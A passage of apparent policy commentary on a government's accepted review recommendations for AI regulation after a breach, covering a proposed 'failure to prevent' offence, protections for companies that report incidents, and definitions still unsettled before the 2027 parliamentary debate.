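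Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations from a government review of the breach. One is that the government consider creating a crime of "failure to prevent", for a company that develops a harmful model and does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Another is that it explore legal protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, similar to existing rules that limit how the government can use what a company discloses. This proposal addresses the Forum's worry that companies will hide problems if a report can be used to punish them. But it would also encourage companies to report near misses to the state, whereas the Forum prefers to keep such reports mostly in private channels.

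The plan is still far from becoming law. The government intends to put its AI standards before parliament in 2027, according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*. It has not yet defined a frontier company, a serious risk or a reportable incident, or decided what counts as "rapidly". Developers will have months to argue about these definitions, and a narrow definition of an incident could mean that the next early warning is voluntary, as the last one was.
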